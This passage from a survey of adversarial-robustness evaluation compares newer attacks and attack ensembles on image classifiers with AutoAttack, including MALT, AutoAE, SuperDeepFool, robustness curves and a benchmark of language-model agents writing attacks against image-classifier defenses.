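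Gains of one or two points would be remarkable on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where other strong attacks have gained far less. The research group trained its own reproductions of the CIFAR and SVHN networks in this table, so other groups' results for the released networks can't confirm the gains. The group did use the public CIFAR-10 network for Zhang and Wang's feature-scattering defense, which has the kind of masking G-PGA was meant to expose. G-PGA reduced robust accuracy to 40.9% on that network, but Croce and Hein had already reduced it to 36.64% with AutoAttack, so G-PGA was about four points weaker.

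### Faster searches and better targets

Some attacks listed as rivals to AutoAttack, such as Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) by Yamamura and colleagues, have beaten only APGD. Xie and colleagues later ran ACG for 100 steps on leading CIFAR-10 models, and on six of them it left robust accuracy 0.88 to 1.33 points higher than AutoAttack did. A follow-up attack by Yamamura and colleagues automatically adjusts the search direction and step size. It is stronger than ACG, especially on ImageNet models, but this is also a comparison between single attacks.

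*Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022) aims mainly for speed and ranks the possible target classes to decide where to search. It reports comparable performance in very little computing time on 12 l∞ and six l2 defenses from RobustBench.

Choosing better targets can also uncover new adversarial examples. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but a class with a lower logit may be easier to reach. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) estimates the distance to each class's boundary much as FAB does, by dividing the gap between the logits by the size of the gap's gradient. If class A's logit is 4 below the correct class's and the gap closes by 2 per unit of distance, its boundary is about 2 units away. If class B's logit is 6 below but the gap closes by 6 per unit,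 its boundary is only about 1 unit away, so B is the better target. FAB repeats the estimate at every step, while MALT computes it once for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD on the nine with the smallest estimated distances. On one ImageNet image, the attack succeeded with the class ranked 52nd by logit.

MALT gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on eight of nine models and tied on the ninth. The margins were at most 0.07 percentage points on four CIFAR-100 models and 0.02 to 0.06 on five ImageNet models, where 0.02 points corresponds to one image. MALT ran 3.4 to 5.2 times as fast. Melamed and colleagues also report that it broke every image that AutoAttack broke.

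To exclude lucky random starts on CIFAR-100, the MALT paper counted an extra success only if the image ended in a class outside AutoAttack's nine targets. These extra successes are good evidence that target choice matters, but the total scores are less conclusive. On Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-100, MALT gave 38.79% and the MALT paper's AutoAttack run gave 38.83%, but Xie and colleagues' AutoAttack run also gave 38.79%. MALT can't improve the choice of targets on CIFAR-10, because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes there.

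### Claims from 2025 and 2026

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimizes eight losses together. It keeps a small set of altered versions of each image. For each loss, it takes the highest value any version has reached, and it tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. One version can therefore raise cross-entropy while another raises the margin loss.

Guo and colleagues compare the attack with APGD and ACG on 17 models but don't claim that it beats AutoAttack. With five versions of each image and 50 iterations, the attack reduced the robust accuracy of Wang, Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 to 67.51%. A single 100-step run of PMA reduced it to 67.33% with less computation.

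Al-Najjar and Jelasity's A+, from April 2026, is closer to PMA. On four CIFAR networks tested in both studies, A+ left robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.11 points higher than PMA did after the same number of steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compare A+ with targeted APGD, not the full ensemble. Like PMA, it shows that one well-designed untargeted run can now come very close to the result of a test that uses thousands of queries.

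### How strong the evidence is

Most of the reported wins are smaller than 0.1 points. Changing the random seed can shift AutoAttack's result by a few hundredths of a point, so a lead of 0.03 points on one network is weak evidence of a stronger attack unless the testers repeat both attacks.

The choice of models matters more than the seeds. The 29 models come from the top of RobustBench, whose rules keep out many defenses that obstruct gradients. FAB and Square Attack add little on such models, so a new attack can match AutoAttack there even if it offers none of AutoAttack's protection against masked gradients. In Ma and colleagues' wider test, attacks that trailed AutoAttack by a few tenths of a point on ordinary models trailed it by many points on imbalanced ones. PMA+ contains no attack that works without gradients, so it could fail badly on a defense such as k-winners-take-all.

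Some attacks have beaten AutoAttack by much larger margins on unusual defenses, but they were fitted to each defense. The search program of Yao and colleagues found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of 23 defenses. Several single attacks also need some fitting. LAFEAT needs extra classifiers, for example, and G-PGA needs a second network. PMA and MALT use fixed settings, so comparing them with AutoAttack is fairer, though Xie and colleagues chose PMA's settings on models that they also used to test it.

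### How much is left to gain

Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with all 16 other attacks and tested the combination on the ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, it gave a robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, or 0.11 lower on average. AutoAttack therefore missed at least 7 to 18 images out of 10,000 that could be attacked successfully on each of these nine models.

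The true number is probably not much larger, because on the same nine models the first five attacks produced most of the reduction in robust accuracy, and the other 12 together lowered it by at most 0.05 points. Guo and colleagues' results also suggest this. They ran APGD with eight losses and five restarts each, and counted an image as broken if any of the 40 runs succeeded. This gave a robust accuracy of 67.33% on a WideResNet-28-10. Xie and colleagues had measured 67.31% on the same model with AutoAttack and 67.20% with the 17 attacks. In a separate analysis, 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 examples that mattered most to Guo and colleagues' attack scored highly on all eight losses, so adding more losses of this kind tends to lead to the same images.

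This agreement can't rule out a larger error, because nearly all of these attacks follow gradients of the same network's output and could miss the same adversarial examples. A certificate would settle the question, but no certified accuracy for these networks comes close to AutoAttack's figures. For ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, a reasonable estimate is that AutoAttack's figure is one or two tenths of a point too high.

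The tenth model, by Bai and colleagues, mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The 17 attacks lowered its robust accuracy from 68.06% to 67.07%, and the last 12 accounted for half of the drop. The model fell from third to fifth among the ten, while the other nine kept their relative order.

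## Ensembles built to replace AutoAttack

On ordinary robust networks, AutoAttack misses so few adversarial examples that a new ensemble can't lower its robust accuracy estimates by much. A successor can still use much less computation, measure robustness at more than one perturbation radius, or adapt the attack to each defense. Adapting the attack helps most on defenses with unusual components.

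Two of the successors share the abbreviation A³, so an "A³" figure can come from either. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster general test. Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and colleagues, is a search program that builds a new attack for each defense.

### Better starting points and fewer wasted steps

Adaptive Auto Attack runs PGD with the margin loss many times on each image. It saves computation by choosing better starting points and dropping images that look hard to attack successfully.

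An older method by Tashiro and colleagues gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1, then takes a few steps that raise or lower each class's logit according to the sign and size of its weight. PGD starts from the resulting image. Liu and colleagues found that successful attacks tended to start from particular weights, which differed between models. Their attack therefore uses random weights in the first run and adds up each class's weights from the successful attacks. In later runs, the weights for the correct class and one other randomly chosen class mostly or always have the same sign as their sums from the first run.

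On some models, successful runs had started by *raising* the correct logit, which Liu and colleagues attributed to gradient masking. The starting direction mattered much more on Zhang and Xu's defense, which has imbalanced gradients, than on Carmon and colleagues' network. Robust accuracy on Zhang and Xu's defense was 42.52% with random weights, 40.01% with the learned signs and 55.47% with the signs reversed. On Carmon and colleagues' network, the three figures were within 0.2 points of each other.

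Before each new run, the attack also drops the images with the lowest loss, starting with 10% before the second run and 20% before the third, and eventually reaching 97%. The remaining images get more steps. A dropped image counts as robust, so dropping the wrong ones can only make the measured robustness too high.

Adaptive Auto Attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on each of 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by an average of 0.1 percentage points. It used about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. On the TRADES network, it gave a robust accuracy of 53.01% with 5.4 million queries over the whole test set, compared with 53.08% and 52.4 million queries for AutoAttack.

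Judging by AutoAttack's fixed budgets, more than half of that saving comes from not running Square Attack, and most of the rest from not running FAB. AutoAttack's two APGD stages alone would need about 11 million queries, roughly twice as many as the new method. However, the new method has no gradient-free attack to use when a defense's gradient is zero. It also saved less on the defenses by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Kim and Wang, where it needed more than a third of AutoAttack's forward passes and two thirds of its backward passes.

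Much of its strength comes from Tashiro and colleagues' method. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, with 500 steps per image, robust accuracy was 60.65% under PGD and 59.74% with that method's random weights. Learning the signs lowered it to 59.65%, and dropping images lowered it to 59.51%.

### Building an ensemble greedily

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduced AutoAE, which automates the choice of attacks. AutoAE starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that breaks the most new images per extra step. Suppose attack A breaks 30 images in 100 steps and attack B breaks 40 in 250 steps. AutoAE adds A first, because A breaks 0.3 images per step and B breaks 0.16. If A missed only 15 of the images that B breaks, B's rate then falls to 0.06, and AutoAE may add a third attack instead.

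The candidates included the two untargeted APGD attacks, FAB, the Carlini–Wagner attack and MultiTargeted. Liu, Peng and Tang built one ensemble for each norm, limited to 1,000 steps in total, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one adversarially trained network per norm. They chose networks ranked only 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards to see whether the ensembles would also work on stronger models.

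AutoAE provably breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many images as the best ensemble that could be built from the same attacks and number of steps. If the best ensemble could break 40 images out of 100, AutoAE would break at least 25. This guarantee is too loose to compare rival tests whose results differ by hundredths of a percentage point, and it covers only the network and images used to build the ensemble.

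In experiments, the two unmodified ensembles gave a lower robust accuracy than the best known figure on 29 of 45 leading RobustBench models. On 22 of the 29, the reduction was less than 0.1 points. It was larger on the five ImageNet models, at 0.18 to 1.44 points.

A few of AutoAE's results look doubtful. It lowered robust accuracy from 67.68% to 64.40% on one l2 network, but by at most 0.04 points on the other 14. On one l∞ network it gave 59.18%, while Adaptive Auto Attack gave 59.53% and Yao and colleagues' program gave 59.56%.

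Liu and colleagues report that an ensemble built specially for the top CIFAR-10 model of the time lowered its robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under their general ensemble. The 46.3% is probably an error. The special ensemble contains only familiar attacks and takes 664 steps, and such attacks don't normally lower an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by another 20 points. RobustBench's best known robust accuracy for this model is also within 0.13 points of AutoAttack's figure.

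### Replacing targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, kept most of AutoAttack and replaced its slowest gradient-based part under the l2 norm. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, often after moving farther than necessary and partly sideways. SuperDeepFool takes the image x̃ that DeepFool found and computes

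x = x₀ + ( ⟨x̃ − x₀, w⟩ / ‖w‖² ) · w,

where x₀ is the original image and w is the gradient at x̃ of the wrong class's logit minus the correct one's. This keeps only the part of the change that is perpendicular to the boundary. If DeepFool changed one pixel by 0.3 and another by 0.1, but only the first affects the decision near x̃, the formula undoes the second change and shortens the total from 0.316 to 0.3. If the shorter change no longer fools the network, the attack runs DeepFool again from there.

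In their variant, AutoAttack++, SuperDeepFool takes the place of targeted APGD. The results below are for six CIFAR-10 models at an l2 radius of 0.5:

| Accuracy on unaltered images | AutoAttack | AutoAttack++ | Gradients per image, AutoAttack | Gradients per image, AutoAttack++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.7% | 82.3% | 82.1% | 1,259 | 600 |
| 90.3% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 1,469 | 668 |
| 89.4% | 63.4% | 62.2% | 1,240 | 432 |
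| 88.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% | 934 | 715 |
| 89.1% | 66.4% | 62.5% | 846 | 614 |
| 88.0% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 721 | 511 |

The variant was 1.3 to 2.9 times as fast by this count. The accuracy results are less credible. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool directly with targeted APGD on 1,000 images and found that the two attacks fooled nearly the same ones, which doesn't fit with gains of about four points. Their AutoAttack runs may also not have been standard. AutoAttack's usual budgets imply about 1,300 gradients per image at 67.6% robust accuracy, not 934 or 721.

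They also tried running SuperDeepFool before the four original attacks. This was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack, because fewer images reached the slower attacks. It is the safer design, since adding an attack can't make the ensemble weaker.

### Measuring robustness at every radius

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) replaces the single radius with a robustness curve, which gives the share of images still classified correctly at every ε. Scionis and colleagues object that one radius gives only one point on this curve, and that AutoAttack can't show how close its result is to the worst case. Their ensembles use attacks that look for the smallest successful change, as FAB does, so a single run gives the whole curve.

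To judge an attack, they use the attack optimality index from AttackBench, the earlier comparison of 102 attack implementations. They first run a large pool of attacks and record the smallest successful change that any of them found for each image. These distances give a curve called the attack frontier. The index for one attack on one model is then

AOI = (ρ(0) · ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − A*),

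where ρ(0) is accuracy on unaltered images, ε_min is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier up to that radius.

Suppose a model classifies two images correctly, and the smallest changes the pool finds are 4 and 8 pixel levels. The frontier stays at 100% up to 4 and at 50% up to 8, so its area is 6. An attack that finds changes of 5 and 8 has an area of 6.5, and its index is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 6) = 75%. An index of 100% means only that the attack did as well as the whole pool, which may have missed smaller changes.

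Scionis and colleagues build their ensembles greedily, as AutoAE does. At each step, they give more queries to whichever attack raises the average index most per added query. Their three ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. The pool of attacks includes a version of APGD that shrinks its radius after a success and expands it after a failure.

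They chose the allocations on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on another 13, using 1,000 images for each. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the allocations carried over well to new models. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models:

| Norm | Average index, AutoAttack | Average index, new ensemble | Models where it matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard radius | Average difference in robust accuracy, in points |
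|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 10 | −0.6 |
| l2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 13 | −1.5 |
| l∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 5 | +0.2 |

(AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii per model and drew straight lines between the results.)

Under l∞, the norm that most leaderboard results use, AutoAttack is still the stronger test at the standard radius. The new ensemble does at least as well in five cases, but four of these are ties, including one on a model with no robustness. One reason may be that the l∞ ensemble uses only 100 of its 12,000 queries on targeted runs and 8,700 on random restarts, while most of AutoAttack's strength comes from targeted APGD. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the new ensemble, because its queries are allocated to get the best result over the whole curve.

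In the l2 tests, even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, but none of these models had been trained for l2 robustness. The group used to choose the allocations included four CIFAR-10 models trained for l2 alone. On these, the 12,000-query ensemble tied with AutoAttack three times and lost once by 0.1 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to miss l2 adversarial examples mainly on models trained for another norm. The largest gap was on an l∞-trained ImageNet model, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new ensemble.

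The new ensembles need a predictable amount of computation, but not always less than AutoAttack. AutoAttack always needs fewer than 12,000 queries per image at one radius, though it would have to repeat the test at each radius to trace a curve.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so the ensembles can't properly judge defenses that mask gradients or include steps with no useful gradient. They suggest adding black-box attacks later. Until then, anyone using these ensembles to test a new kind of defense would lack the check for masked gradients that Square Attack provides in AutoAttack.

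### How the ranking changes with the radius

Robustness curves can cross, so the best model at one radius may not be the best at another. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack at ten radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models changed rank by at least five places under l2. Under l∞, all ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places.

Some changes in the ranking are inevitable, because at a radius of zero it depends only on accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 comparison also mixes models trained for different norms. Under l∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that changed order beyond the standard radius, so most of the l∞ changes must occur at smaller radii.

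The effect can still be large. At an l2 radius of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained for l1, l2 and l∞ robustness together kept 58.9% accuracy, while one trained only for l∞ kept 70.3%. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger radius, and the first network is slightly more robust overall across the full range of radii.

Scionis and colleagues rank models over the full range with a second index. For each image, they take the largest change that any model withstands, and they combine these values into a "defense frontier". A model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. The two networks just described score 60.4% and 59.5%. This score doesn't require choosing a radius, but it gives weight to large changes that may alter what an image shows, and adding a new model to the pool can change all the scores.

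### Fitting the attack to each defense

Every ensemble above runs the same attacks on each model. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that a proper adaptive attack can't be automated. Yao and colleagues wrote a program to test how much of the work a computer can do.

The program first looks for a version of the network that is easier to attack by removing individual layers and replacing steps that are hard to differentiate with smooth approximations (BPDA). It then tests 64 combinations of attack, loss function and settings on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one combination remains. It repeats this search on the images that the chosen attack failed on, normally until it has three attacks. Finally, it checks the resulting adversarial examples on the original network.

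Yao and colleagues tested 24 models. To make the comparison fairer, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defenses that needed it. These results show the range:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Search program | Minutes, AutoAttack | Minutes, attack found | Minutes, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.51% | 638 | 282 | 575 |
| Zhang and Wang | 36.74% | 37.11% | 381 | 302 | 726 |
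| Robust network with random rotation | 49.53% | 41.99% | 255 | 462 | 900 |
| JEM with JPEG compression and distorted scores | 15.27% | 5.24% | 261 | 79 | 746 |
| Stutz and colleagues, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 101 | 108 | 296 |
| Stutz and colleagues, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 101 | 205 | 659 |

The attack found for Carmon and colleagues' network runs more than twice as fast as AutoAttack, but finding and running it takes about a third longer than running AutoAttack. The search is worthwhile on defenses with unusual parts. One such defense adds JPEG compression and a score-distorting layer to JEM. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 5.15% for JEM alone, so the additions seemed to add ten percentage points. When the program removed the distorting layer, almost all of the apparent gain disappeared.

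Stutz and colleagues' defense rejects inputs that it flags as adversarial, which AutoAttack wasn't designed to handle. The best earlier result against it was 31.6%, from a hand-made attack combined with black-box attacks. The program did better with eight attacks, even though its building blocks lacked an important part of the hand-made attack.

The program doesn't always match experts. It left another detector with 3.07% robust accuracy, which Tramèr and colleagues had reduced to 0%. It also fell short of their result on the k-winners-take-all network, but Yao and colleagues had removed the method behind the expert attack to see whether the program could find another. These results suggest that a computer can do much of the trial and error in an adaptive attack. Yao and colleagues accept that the program can only combine techniques it has been given, and that people still have to invent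 new ones.

### Attacks written by language-model agents

A language model that can write and run code isn't limited to a list of components. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents could break 75 implementations of defenses, 51 from real research code and 24 from a self-study course that had rewritten published defenses to be easy to analyze. The agent received the defense's code and 1,000 images, and had to return the images altered by no more than the allowed limit. An attack succeeded if it cut accuracy to less than half its value on the unaltered images.

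The researchers divided the task into four steps. The agent had to run the defense on an image, make it differentiable, run a one-step FGSM attack, and extend this to a multi-step attack like PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defenses, the second for 22 and the third for 13, and it broke 11. On the course exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13.

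Messy code caused much of the difficulty. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Giving an agent a published attack on the defense didn't help much. Running the agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

These rates are out of date, since coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. They also don't show how agents compare with AutoAttack, because the benchmark's main results don't include an AutoAttack run on the same defenses. Even a perfect agent might not score 100%, because a defense that truly keeps more than half of its accuracy under attack can't count as broken.

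Unlike a fixed ensemble, an agent can find the step that blocks the gradient, write a replacement for it, and change its approach after seeing why an attack failed. The two could also work together. The agent would write a differentiable copy of the defense, and AutoAttack's components would attack that copy in place of the plain PGD that the benchmark's agents wrote as their last step.

The disadvantage is that an agent's results are harder to compare. An agent may attack one defense well and another poorly, perhaps only because the second one's code is older. A newer model, a larger budget or a second attempt could also change the score, so defenses that score 60% and 55% may have faced attacks of very different strength. The adversarial examples are still easy to check, so RobustBench could accept an agent's result in its "best known" column and keep the AutoAttack column as the common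 test.
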